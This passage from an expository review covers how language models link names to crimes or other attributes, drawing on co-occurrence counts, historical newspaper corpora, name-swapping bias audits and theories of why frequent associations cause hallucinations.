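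Correct answers generally co-occurred even more with the entity in the question, so Ni and colleagues used the counts to detect errors. A small network given only the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.840, and adding the co-occurrence count raised this to 0.877. The method works for film directors, but it could fail for a court reporter like Bernklau. His name appeared with crimes for years, so a detector that treats frequent co-occurrence as a sign of truth would tend to classify the accusation against him as correct.

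### Newspaper archives as training data

Most of these counts come from Wikipedia, but much more newspaper text is becoming available for training. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Harvard and the Boston Public Library made from 1,473,635 scanned newspaper pages published between 1795 and 1930. It contains 16.3 billion tokens, about a third of them in advertisements.

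To find the borders between articles, the pipeline first cuts each page into "crops", rectangles around an uninterrupted run of text or a picture. A headline stays with its article, and the average page has 56 crops. People drew or corrected more than 47,000 rectangles on 1,020 pages, and the team trained the program that draws them on about 70 percent of those pages. On 153 of the remaining pages, kept for testing, 92.7 percent of the rectangles the program drew were right, and it found 91 percent of those it should have. Another program then reads the text of each crop separately, so it doesn't read straight across two columns.

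A crop may contain only part of an article, because articles can continue in the next column or on another page, so the pipeline also puts the crops in reading order. It groups narrow text crops into columns by their horizontal position, assigns the remaining crops to those columns, and reads each column from top to bottom, starting on the left. Compared with 723 pages that people had corrected, it put 80.8 percent of crops in exactly the right position. The overall sequence was usually close to correct, but one misplaced crop can shift many others out of position. Cargnelutti and colleagues expect the method to fail on layouts that don't follow columns.

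Training a model on single crops avoids most accidental mixing but splits long articles. Joining the crops in reading order keeps those articles together, but it also puts unrelated articles next to each other, such as the end of a murder report directly before a wedding notice. If the order is wrong, the wedding couple's names could end up in the middle of the murder report.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, mostly from scanned periodicals. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand, and nine were beyond repair. Some had two columns interleaved line by line, and some contained a fragment of a neighbouring article. The sample is small, and Kocur worked without the page images, but misread letters were a much smaller problem than lost layout. A filter for garbled words can't catch lost layout, because the lines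 are readable but in the wrong order.

Old newspapers also make it harder to tell people apart. The Boston pipeline tagged 142 million mentions of people but only about 381,000 distinct name forms. "Smith" alone accounts for 612,147 mentions. A count of how often "Smith" appears with "murder" would combine all the Smiths in Boston's papers, and the text is just as ambiguous for a model trained on it. The tagger also makes errors, such as counting God as a person, the third most frequent in its output.

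### News invented by models of the past

Kocur trained three language models from scratch on the Polish text. They are tiny by current standards, with at most 349 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Kocur prompted the two larger models with the opening of a typical news item, "We are informed from Warsaw that".

The 107-million-parameter model continued with the arrest of someone called Spirydonowicz, then switched to a charity notice and a joke about an officer who stabs the narrator and wags his tail. The largest model wrote that Spirydonowa, a lieutenant-colonel's widow, had given birth to a son in London. It then added notices for an exhibition called "Napoleon in Egypt" and a rally of Austrian millers, with dates and places for both.

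The surnames are nearly the same because Kocur used the same random seed for both models. One model linked the name to an arrest and the other to a birth, and either event would look normal in a newspaper of the time. The two samples show that even a small model can write a plausible news item about a named person without a source, but they can't show where the name came from or whether the corpus connects it with either event.

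Kocur also asked about events after 1918. The largest model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It put Poland's entry into the European Union in 1669, as part of a dynastic union, and the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising in 1830 and 1831, when an earlier uprising took place. Each answer was fluent and gave the closest thing that the model's training text could have contained.

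Some invented passages repeated the prejudices of the period. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model wrote an antisemitic passage blaming Jewish tavern-keepers for drunkenness. The largest model produced population figures that contradicted each other within three lines.

### Where the counts run out

Wikipedia is a poor substitute for a news corpus when studying private people. Ni and colleagues used it because companies don't disclose their training text, and they gave their error detector a count of zero for any entity they couldn't find there. A local reporter or a witness would often get a zero, even if newspapers had printed the name hundreds of times. The same count also means different things in the two kinds of text. Riedel and colleagues found that a New York Times sentence naming two related entities was roughly twice as likely as a Wikipedia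 sentence to omit the relation between them.

The counts also depend on the unit of text that names must share. Elazar and colleagues counted names that share a sentence, which would miss nearly everything about Bernklau because a byline is outside the article's sentences. Ni and colleagues counted names that share a document, which would include the byline but also every other name on a newspaper page whose articles were badly separated.

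Ni and colleagues report correlations and don't claim that popularity causes the errors. A famous director has usually made more films, for example, so naming that director could be a reasonable guess when a model hasn't learned the answer. Elazar and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, but only for models whose training text they could search. They couldn't search the training text of the published version of RoBERTa, so they trained their own copy on the text that BERT had used.

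Kocur has released the Polish corpus, the models and their intermediate versions. A researcher could therefore look up every article that mentions Spirydonowicz, count the arrests, and check whether the text contains any basis for predicting one.

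## Tests that change only the name

Counts show which links a model could have learned from its training text, and a name-swapping test shows whether it uses them. A researcher could ask a model whether the sentence "Anna Keller attended the fraud trial on Monday" describes a defendant, then replace her name with an unfamiliar one, such as "Marta Lindqvist", and ask again. Only the name changes, so if the answers differ, the name caused the difference. Since the sentence contains nothing else about either woman, the model must be relying on something it learned about the names in training.

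A difference between one pair of answers proves little, because models also react to trivial changes. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) calls a model biased only if its output shifts systematically over many pairs. A model that picks its words at random can also give different answers to the same question, so some tests generate hundreds of answers for each name and compare the two sets.

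### What makes a swap fair

The replacement should differ from the original in only one respect. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replace "boy" with "girl" in "The conversation with that boy was irritating." "Woman" would also change the person's age, and "sister" would also change the relationship to the speaker. For names, this means replacing a person's name with another person's name and a company's name with another company's name.

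The grammar also has to stay correct. If a man's name replaces a woman's, "her speech" has to become "his speech". Automatic swaps often miss this. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of such swaps, leaves pronouns and shortened forms of the old name unchanged. An article that introduces Marta Lindqvist and then quotes "Keller" seems to be about two people, and an odd answer from the model may reflect only that confusion.

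Finally, the text must still describe something possible after the name is changed. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu excluded sentences with phrases like "US President Donald Trump" because they would be misleading with another politician's name. They kept 450 sentences from European news outlets and wrote a male and a female version of each by hand.

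If changing only the name changes a model's answer, the model has made a mistake when the rest of the text settles the answer. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) uses sentences such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties". This describes a conflict of interest whoever X is, so the answer should not depend on the name. A prompt like "Donald is a" has no correct ending, so a difference between two names shows that the model treats them differently, but not that it is wrong to do so.

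### Prompts without a right answer

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested whether a first name alone makes a model write about a famous person, using models that are old and small by current standards. The largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8 percent after "Donald" alone, 99.0 percent after an opening about a CNN report, and 34.1 percent even when the speaker was introducing "my best friend, Donald". Robert Mueller's surname was unlikely after "Robert" alone but got 82.2 percent in the CNN prompt. A news setting can thus be enough to make a model link a common first name to a particular person.

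The effect varied with the kind of training text. For people often in the US news, GPT-2 completed the CNN prompt with the famous surname in 62.0 percent of cases. A model trained on Wikipedia did so in 18.3 percent of cases, and one trained on fiction in 7.0 percent. These models also differ in size and design, so the training text probably explains only part of the difference.

Shwartz and colleagues then had the models write 50 endings to "[Name] is a" for each of many common names. They removed the name and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names an ending belonged to. For GPT-2's endings, the F1 was 0.966 for Bernie and 0.922 for Donald, against an average of 0.549. The endings for Donald were also more negative than average, scoring 0.546 compared with 0.331. But the endings for Alice scored 0.620, which news coverage of a politician doesn't explain.

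Shwartz and colleagues also used 26 short passages about two people, each with a question whose answer should change when the two names are swapped. RoBERTa-large, after fine-tuning on a standard set of reading questions, failed to swap its answer 9.8 percent of the time, and 34.6 percent when one of the names was Hillary. Its F1 on the ordinary test was 0.944, so the usual score did not reveal the problem. After fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about everyday situations, the same model failed only 2.5 percent of the time. They suspect that the puzzles helped because the names in them don't refer to anyone in particular.

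In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 708-million-parameter model on 14.6 million English news articles from the WMT-19 collection. They inserted 34 first names, 29 occupations and 10 countries into openings such as "My coworker, [Name], is a". The model wrote 1,000 continuations of each, and automatic classifiers scored their sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

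To compare two sets of scores, S and S′, they used the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W(S, S′) = average over τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

Here τ is the score above which a text counts as positive. For each τ, the formula compares the shares of positive texts in the two sets. If every text about bakers scored 0.6 and every text about accountants scored 0.5, the shares would differ only for τ between 0.5 and 0.6, and the distance would be 0.1. For GPT-2's texts about these two occupations, the distance was 0.13, with the texts about bakers more positive.

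Human raters scored 50 of the news-trained model's continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.333. For Libya and Iceland it was 0.291. Huang and colleagues had picked the ten countries that drew the most positive or negative text, so these two are extreme cases. They tested common first names such as Emily and Jamal, so their results concern groups of people rather than individuals in the news.

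They also tried to remove the differences with further training. Whenever an article contained one of the chosen names or occupations, the program swapped in another and added a penalty if the model reacted differently. One version penalised any difference in the model's internal state, the numbers from which it predicts the next words. The other passed those numbers through a small sentiment classifier and penalised only a difference in sentiment. The total penalty was:

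L = L(next word) + λ · L(difference)

A larger weight λ puts more emphasis in training on treating the names alike. Both versions reduced the sentiment gaps. When people scored the text, the sentiment penalty cut the designer-accountant distance from 0.333 to 0.056.

The table shows the drawbacks for the news-trained model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A value of 18 is like choosing among 18 equally likely words. "Relevant" is the share of continuations that scored as close in meaning to the prompt on an automatic measure.

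| Further training | Perplexity, occupations | Relevant, occupations | Perplexity, names | Relevant, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 17.9% | 17.9 | 14.3% |
| Internal-state penalty, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 17.8 | 13.6% |
| Internal-state penalty, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 18.1 | 7.5% |
| Sentiment penalty, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 17.8 | 14.6% |
| Sentiment penalty, λ = 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 17.9 | 9.5% |

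Perplexity hardly changed, even on articles that contained the chosen words, but the generated text became less relevant to the prompt. With λ at 1,000, the internal-state penalty led the model to write almost the same irrelevant sentences whether the new job was as a sheriff or a designer. A mild sentiment penalty had no measurable downside for names.

Neither penalty distinguishes false links from true ones. If a developer applied the internal-state penalty to Anna Keller's name, it would weaken both her false link with fraud and her true link with reporting.

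### Texts that state the answer

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a name could override the facts in a text that a model was asked to summarise. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality, and replaced the name with that of someone from another country. The models had learned to summarise from news articles. In one case, the researchers renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard as Naoki Tsukahara. The biography still described a former athlete from France, but the summary stated that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

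The table gives the percentage of summaries that state the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the nationality given in the article. The last column is the average number of consecutive words that the model copied from the article. All four models learned to summarise from XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries.

| Model | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Words copied in a row |
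|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters fine-tuned | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| BART, adapters | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| PEGASUS | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 8.5 |

BART mostly writes in its own words and made far more errors than PEGASUS, which copies long stretches. PEGASUS's low error rate may partly reflect this copying, which leaves less room for invented details, but a separate test suggests that it had also learned weaker links between names and countries. Ladhak and colleagues had each model complete "[Name] is a citizen of" before any fine-tuning. BART got the country right for 71 percent of the Asian names and PEGASUS for 44 percent. The countries each model predicted best from names alone also tended to be the ones it wrongly inserted into summaries, with a correlation of about 0.8 for both models.

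BART also made fewer of these errors when it was fine-tuned on cleaner articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or from the New York Times instead of XSum, which is known to be noisy. Training fewer parameters reduced the errors too. Training only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, cut the overall error rate from 12.9 to 6.7 percent without more copying and with only a small loss in summary quality. Training only the last layer cut it to 4.6 percent, but with more copying and worse summaries. The same nationalities had the highest error rates in every case.

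Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia to see whether the errors depended on the particular people or only on the kind of name. The error rate was 26 percent for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese names, but only 4 percent for German and 2 percent for French. BART evidently didn't need any information about an individual to assign a nationality.

In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) examined TACRED, a standard dataset for relation extraction. Each sentence has two marked entities, and the model has to name the relation that the sentence states between them, if any. The 15,509 test sentences have only 420 different names as their subjects, and one company, ShopperTrak, appears in 270 of them. When the researchers hid everything except the names, a leading model called LUKE gave the right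 relation for more than 70 percent of the sentences. A high score on TACRED is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the rest of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues replaced people and organisations with random ones of the same type, drawn mostly from a list of more than 900,000 names from Wikipedia. Before this, they discarded some sentences because over 10 percent had incorrect labels, including one that classed Bank of America as a person. The F1 score fell from 0.727 to 0.450 for LUKE and from 0.746 to 0.493 for a second model, IRE. Wang and colleagues describe the drops as 30 to 50 percent, and these two are 38 and 34 percent.

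Wang and colleagues kept swapping in new names until the model answered incorrectly, up to a limit of 200, so the drops don't show the effect of a single random swap. If a model failed on one name in a hundred, and the failures were independent, it would fail at least once in 200 tries on 87 percent of sentences. LUKE failed on a smaller share, so for many sentences the choice of name probably made little difference.

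Some of the errors occur in ordinary crime reporting, such as a sentence about the killing of Carol Daniels, whose body was found in a church in Oklahoma. LUKE correctly extracted the state where she died, but found no relation when her name was replaced with Mao Weiming. In a sentence about a loan, the replacement names were the American Association of University Women and its Willingboro Chapter. LUKE reported that one organisation was a member of the other, which is true but is not what the sentence says. In this case a learned association overrode the text, whereas in the Daniels case LUKE failed to extract a relation that the text states.

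Not every swap was fair. One sentence is about the son of Ilan Ramon, Israel's first astronaut, and replacing Ramon's name with a random one makes it false. A model might reasonably be less confident about the altered sentence, even though it still states who the father is.

Wang and colleagues also tested remedies. One, called CoRE, estimates the influence of the names from the model's prediction when given only the names. It raised LUKE's score after the swaps from 0.450 to 0.617. An older approach, entity masking, replaces names with generic markers (*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, 2025).

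### Bias that was already in the articles

A summary can look biased because the article it summarizes was biased. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, counted words such as "he", "mother" and "women" in two standard sets of news articles. In the CNN and Daily Mail set, 62 percent of these words referred to men, compared with 74 percent in XSum. Articles with more male words were often about sport, and those with more female words about family.

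Steen and Markert then scored some deliberately simple summarising programs. A common measure compares the balance of male and female words in the summaries with an even split, so 0 means no bias. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a program that chose three sentences at random scored 0.15, although it can't favour anyone. A program designed to be sexist, which picked sentences about men from sports stories and sentences about women from family stories, scored 0.02. Steen and Markert then compared the summaries with the balance in the articles instead. The random program's score fell to 0.02, as it should. But a program that merely wrote longer summaries for sports stories than for family stories scored 0.14, still worse than the sexist program's 0.10.

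To keep the topic the same for men and women, the researchers swapped names within the same article. They used newswire articles in which human annotators had already marked every name and every word that refers to the same person, so a program could change first names, pronouns and titles consistently. The program made 20 versions of each of 683 articles, with the same person a man in some versions and a woman in others.

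Steen and Markert held the topics constant and found that the gender of a name had almost no effect on whether any of seven versions of BART, PEGASUS and Llama 2 mentioned the person. To check that the test could detect such a bias, they told one Llama 2 model to focus on women. The odds of being mentioned then differed by 71 percent between the sexes.

The results differed for people whom the models named but the articles did not. Depending on the model, between 81 and 94 percent of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men. Many were the people whose names the researchers had replaced. The models apparently associated an old news event with the original name and produced that name, even though the article gave a different one. Llama 2 supplied Mikhail Gorbachev and Erich Honecker among its most frequent names. Here the learned link runs from the event to the name, and it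 overrides the text just as a link from a name to an event does.

BART and PEGASUS also named journalists who had nothing to do with the article, usually as its author. The version of BART trained on BBC articles produced the name of one contributor, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times. This false association may come from bylines. The same model called women the "first woman" or "first female" in a post 23 times, but used the equivalent phrase for a man only once.

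### Politicians and companies in newer models

Researchers have since run much larger tests on newer models. In 2025, Elbouanani and colleagues inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into their 450 news sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Qwen, and the researchers tested them in six languages. For each sentence they calculated the entropy of the answers:

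H = −Σ p(label) · log p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of names that received a given label. H is zero if every name gets the same label. If 90 percent of the names get "negative" and 10 percent get "neutral", H is 0.47 bits.

All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent answers. The models rated the same sentence more positively when it named a left-wing or centrist politician and more negatively when it named a far-right one. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family.

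Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. The political differences largely disappeared, which suggests that the ratings depended on what the models had learned about the politicians. A few small differences remained, with lower ratings for Russian and other non-Western names. This control separates the two explanations that Ladhak and colleagues had to distinguish. What the models had learned about the individual mattered most here, unlike in the nationality test.

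The 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues covers 16 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and 1.9 billion data points. It adds countries and 1,200 companies, and tasks such as detecting misconduct or regulatory breaches. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. To check these artificial sentences, the researchers compared the results with those from real news, tweets and fact-checks, and found strong correlations.

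A name's score is positive if models rate it more favourably than the average name in the same sentence, and negative if less favourably. Google scored +0.82, the Venezuelan oil company PDVSA −0.59 and the Japanese power company TEPCO −0.28. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the low scores may reflect heavy coverage of PDVSA's governance and of the Fukushima nuclear disaster. TEPCO ran the Fukushima plant, so that link is true, but it shouldn't influence how a model reads an unrelated sentence that already contains the answer.

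Scores also depend on the task. Israel's average score was +0.15 on three tasks but −0.43 when models had to detect breaches of international law. Financial companies did well on product quality and badly on regulatory violations. An average over all tasks would hide links between a name and one kind of wrongdoing, and those links matter most for false accusations.

As in the earlier study, larger models showed more bias. Fine-tuning to follow instructions reduced it but didn't change which names did well or badly. The audit leaves out closed models such as GPT and Gemini. It tests only single sentences, so it can't show whether a full article would weaken the effect. It also uses prominent names, and none of these experiments tested people with far less coverage, such as a court reporter or a witness.

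### From the name back to the training text

A name-swapping test can show that a model relies on a name, but not which training text caused it to. Ladhak and colleagues traced the nationality errors to pretraining, since BART could already predict the countries before fine-tuning, but they could not say why Asian names had such strong links. The training text might stereotype Asian people, languages such as Korean and Vietnamese might be more clearly tied to one country than Swahili is, or the names might be easier to recognise from their spelling.

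Even the stage of training that introduced a bias can be hard to guess. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared how gender and ethnicity affected the ratings given by pretrained models and by simple classifiers trained only on Amazon product reviews. The simple classifiers were more biased overall. One of them changed its rating of a German sentence from very positive to very negative when the person in it belonged to a minority. Product reviews alone can produce such a bias, but someone who tested only the pretrained models might have attributed it to web text or news.

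A test that finds no bias is also inconclusive, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out, because it covers only the biases its designers thought of. A model might treat Keller's name like any other when classifying a sentence but still call her a fraudster when asked who she is.

Huang and colleagues had every article used to train their news model, so they were better placed than most to look for causes. But they measured only the model's output. To show that particular articles caused a link, they would have had to train a second model on the same collection without those articles and repeat the swaps.

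## Theories of why the frequent association wins

A model may have learned that Anna Keller is a reporter and still answer that she committed fraud. A name-swapping test can show that her name causes the error, but not why the model produces the wrong association instead of the right one. In most theories, parts of the prompt compete to determine the answer, and the association that was more common in training starts with an advantage. Kalai and colleagues address a different case, in which a model guesses despite having no good answer.

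### Cues that compete

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide answering a question into three steps. The model picks out a cue in the prompt, the cue brings up something the model has learned, and the model answers from that. They call the cue a "key" and what it brings up a "task", such as a link between a scientist and a theory. A prompt usually contains several cues, so the probability of an answer is a weighted average:

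P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(cue, task | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, cue, task)

Each pair's starting weight, π, comes from the training text. It is the cue's share of all cues multiplied by the fraction of the cue's appearances that involve the task.

Suppose a user asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but training text links special relativity with Einstein so often that a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not". Similarly, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the user needs the car there.

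The main theorem compares a misleading pair of cue and task, the shortcut, with the pair that the prompt supports:

P(wrong | prompt) / P(right | prompt) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct pair)] × [r(shortcut) / r(correct pair)] ≳ 1

Here r is the probability that a pair leads to its own answer, and ≳ means "at least roughly". The theorem assumes that:

- only two cues and two tasks have any real weight;
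- the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weights;
- each pair almost never leads to the other's answer, and the shortcut leads to its own answer at least as reliably as the correct pair does.

If the prompt can't affect which association wins, only the training frequencies can. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more frequent pair, so the shortcut wins. The theorem therefore shows what happens if a model ignores the decisive words, but doesn't establish that models ignore them. The proof also drops a factor that compares how much of each cue's training text involves either task. That factor could be well below 1, and then a slightly more frequent shortcut would lose.

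Hu and colleagues expect the theorem to fail when the two cues often appeared together in training, because the model may then have learned which one matters in which context. They also don't expect the shortcut to cause errors if the model never learned it strongly. In a looser version of the theorem, the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any pair by up to B, and the shortcut is sure to win only if it is more than B² times as frequent as the competing pair. When B is 3, it has to be more than nine times as frequent.

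### The odds of a wrong answer

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose that the wording of a question can affect which association wins. They asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician on the Warner Bros. label who had no association with an act called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him. Both men were on the label, and Tong and colleagues suggest that training text may associate it more closely with Clapton.

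Their formula gives the odds of a right answer. Turned over, it gives the odds of a wrong one:

P(wrong) / P(right) ∝ [π(wrong cue) / π(right cue)] × [P(question | wrong cue) / P(question | right cue)]

The π terms are the cues' frequencies in training. The other ratio compares how well the cues fit the question, meaning how strongly the question's words are associated with each cue in the training text. The sign ∝ means that the relation includes an unknown constant, which is set to 1 in the following figures.

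If the wrong cue is 4 times as frequent and the right cue fits the question 2.5 times better, the odds of the wrong answer are 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, which gives it 1.6 / 2.6, or 62 percent, of the probability. If the right cue fits 5 times better, the odds fall to 0.8. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then be right, but one that samples answers according to their probabilities would still be wrong 44 percent of the time.

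The formula assumes that the text around the question favours neither cue, that each cue reliably leads to its answer, and that a cue's fit inside the model mirrors co-occurrence in the training text. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption doesn't follow from the mathematics.

They looked for links between scientists and phrases from their profiles by having Llama 3.1 8B describe pairs of scientists. A phrase from one scientist's profile, such as the name of an award, appeared more often in descriptions of that scientist than in descriptions of the other. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for pairs the model had confused in an earlier question and 32 points for pairs it had told apart, so strong links are normal in correct answers too. The larger difference was in how the links combined. For wrong answers, 19.3 percent of phrase pairs favoured opposite answers, compared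 with 13.7 percent for correct answers. Tong and colleagues also varied training frequency directly and found that it shifted the models' preferences.

### A test with similar scientists

Hu and colleagues tested their theory with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions. They took the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and had a program find the most similar pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote a paragraph that fitted both scientists in a pair, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. One paragraph describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

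The models received the two names and the question and could not search the web. Hu and colleagues also asked them separately whether the deciding fact was true of each candidate, for example whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the table, "Both facts right" is the share of a model's errors for which it answered both separate questions correctly. The last two columns give the error rate by whether the wrong candidate was the more famous one. All figures are percentages.

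| Model and thinking setting | Error rate | Both facts right | Wrong candidate not more famous | Wrong candidate more famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90 | 60.66 | 34.19 | 17.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22 | 36.26 | 8.83 | 4.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23 | 55.10 | 41.25 | 34.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56 | 45.31 | 13.16 | 8.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50 | 78.08 | 3.53 | 1.84 |
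| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15 | 80.43 | 4.24 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76 | 57.56 | 15.37 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26 | 53.00 | 13.52 | 8.20 |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions, so its rank among the models means little.

Many of the errors involved facts that the models got right when asked about each one separately. Some of those answers were probably right by chance, because a model that reliably gets one fact right and picks the other answer at random gets both right half the time. At its low setting, Claude got both facts right in 424 of its 699 errors and exactly one right in 266, so chance could account for a good part of the 424. At Gemini's low setting, the counts were 57 and 16, so chance can't account for most of the 57.

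When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, six of the eight settings made no errors, and the worst error rate was 3.38 percent. The models could evidently compare facts given in the prompt, but often failed to use facts they had to recall. Including the facts doesn't always prevent errors, though. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, each with the decisive detail in the prompt. Gemini got 3.6 percent wrong, and DeepSeek without reasoning got 36.4 percent wrong.

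More thinking reduced Claude's error rate on ScientistQA from 23.90 to 6.22 percent. Its training text was the same at both settings, so it must have made better use of the question or of what it had learned. The theorem's assumption that the prompt can't shift the balance therefore looks too strong, at least for models that reason at length.

The models answered ten questions incorrectly in all eight settings. The correct answer to one was Jennifer Doudna, but the models all chose Frances Arnold. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models share the same shortcuts, though a faulty question would also lead to wrong answers in every setting.

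### Fame does not explain the errors

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, rather than a general preference for the more famous person. They scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3 percent of the questions, but models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest in every setting. Error rates were also lower when at least one candidate was in the top 1 percent for fame.

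The result doesn't fit the simplest reading of the theorem well, because a famous person's name is also a more frequent cue. But fame may have two opposite effects. It could make a model more likely to choose the famous candidate, but it also makes the model more likely to have learned the fact that rules that candidate out. Errors were more common when that fact was missed. When GPT-5.2, at its high setting, had only one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46 percent of the time if it had missed the fact about the wrong candidate, and 32 percent of the time if it had missed the fact about the right one. The other seven settings showed the same pattern. The comparison can't separate the two effects of fame, so it rules out fame as the whole explanation but not as part of it.

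Hu and colleagues couldn't see the models' training text, so they never measured the frequencies their theory depends on. Instead, they inferred from the models' errors that a person and an attribute were strongly linked. To test the theory properly, someone would have to count how often the two appear together in the training text, and then predict which questions a model will get wrong.

### A fragment that outweighs the prompt

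Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute errors to subsequences of the prompt, which are any selection of its tokens in their original order, with or without gaps. In their example, the open model Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes Elton John, who is English, because "successful singer" and "El" affect the answer more than "born in New York". If the prompt adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John becomes even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

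Sun and colleagues measure the association between a fragment and a phrase in the output as follows:

Ψ(phrase, fragment) = log [P(phrase in output | fragment in prompt) / P(phrase in output)]

This is PMI, applied to a fragment and an output instead of two words. If the fragments act independently, their scores add up:

log P(phrase | prompt) = log P(phrase) + Σ Ψ(phrase, fragment)

If a false phrase and the true one are about equally common overall, the one with the higher total wins, and a single short, common fragment can decide which one that is.

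Independence is a poor assumption for news, where a single topic brings many words together. In Keller's archive, 2 percent of articles mention fraud. The rate is 60 percent, or 30 times as high, both among articles with her name and among court reports. Adding the two scores would multiply the 2 percent by 900 and give a probability of 1,800 percent, but the true rate for her court reports is still 60 percent. Sun and colleagues offer this part of their theory as intuition, not rigorous proof. They prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can store different fragments almost separately, but that doesn't make the fragments independent in the text.

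A limit on how strongly training can correct an association explains why a model learns common fragments of text better. In a simplified transformer, this limit is proportional to how often the fragment appears, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction after it and the actual frequency of the next word. If two predictions are equally far off, but one fragment is 100 times rarer, its limit is 100 times lower. A model can therefore stay badly wrong about a rare fragment because training hardly corrects it.

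### Tracing an error to the training text

To find the fragment behind an error, Sun and colleagues make 512 versions of the prompt, replacing random tokens with similar ones, and check which versions still produce the false phrase. Their program scores each token by its association with that phrase and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each of the other tokens to these, keeps the best 20 combinations, and repeats this to build longer fragments.

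A fragment that causes an error should cause the same error in other prompts. For example, when GPT-4o was given the web address of a scientific paper, it misidentified the paper as a famous one called "Adam". Parts of the address produced the same wrong title even when the researchers surrounded them with random tokens or a sentence about a cat.

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fragments half the length of the original prompt reproduced the false phrase 46.5 percent of the time across seven kinds of prompt, compared with 19.8 percent for fragments from the next best method. The rate was only 29 percent for biographies, the prompts most like questions about people in the news, though no other method exceeded 5 percent on them.

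Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could search its roughly 400 million documents. For each fragment, they found the documents that contained it and calculated the share that also contained the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the error in Olmo. Unlike a name-swapping test, this search connects a particular error to particular documents. But Sun and colleagues did not retrain Olmo without those documents to see whether the errors disappeared.

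### Why a model guesses

Some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, may appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining alone, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

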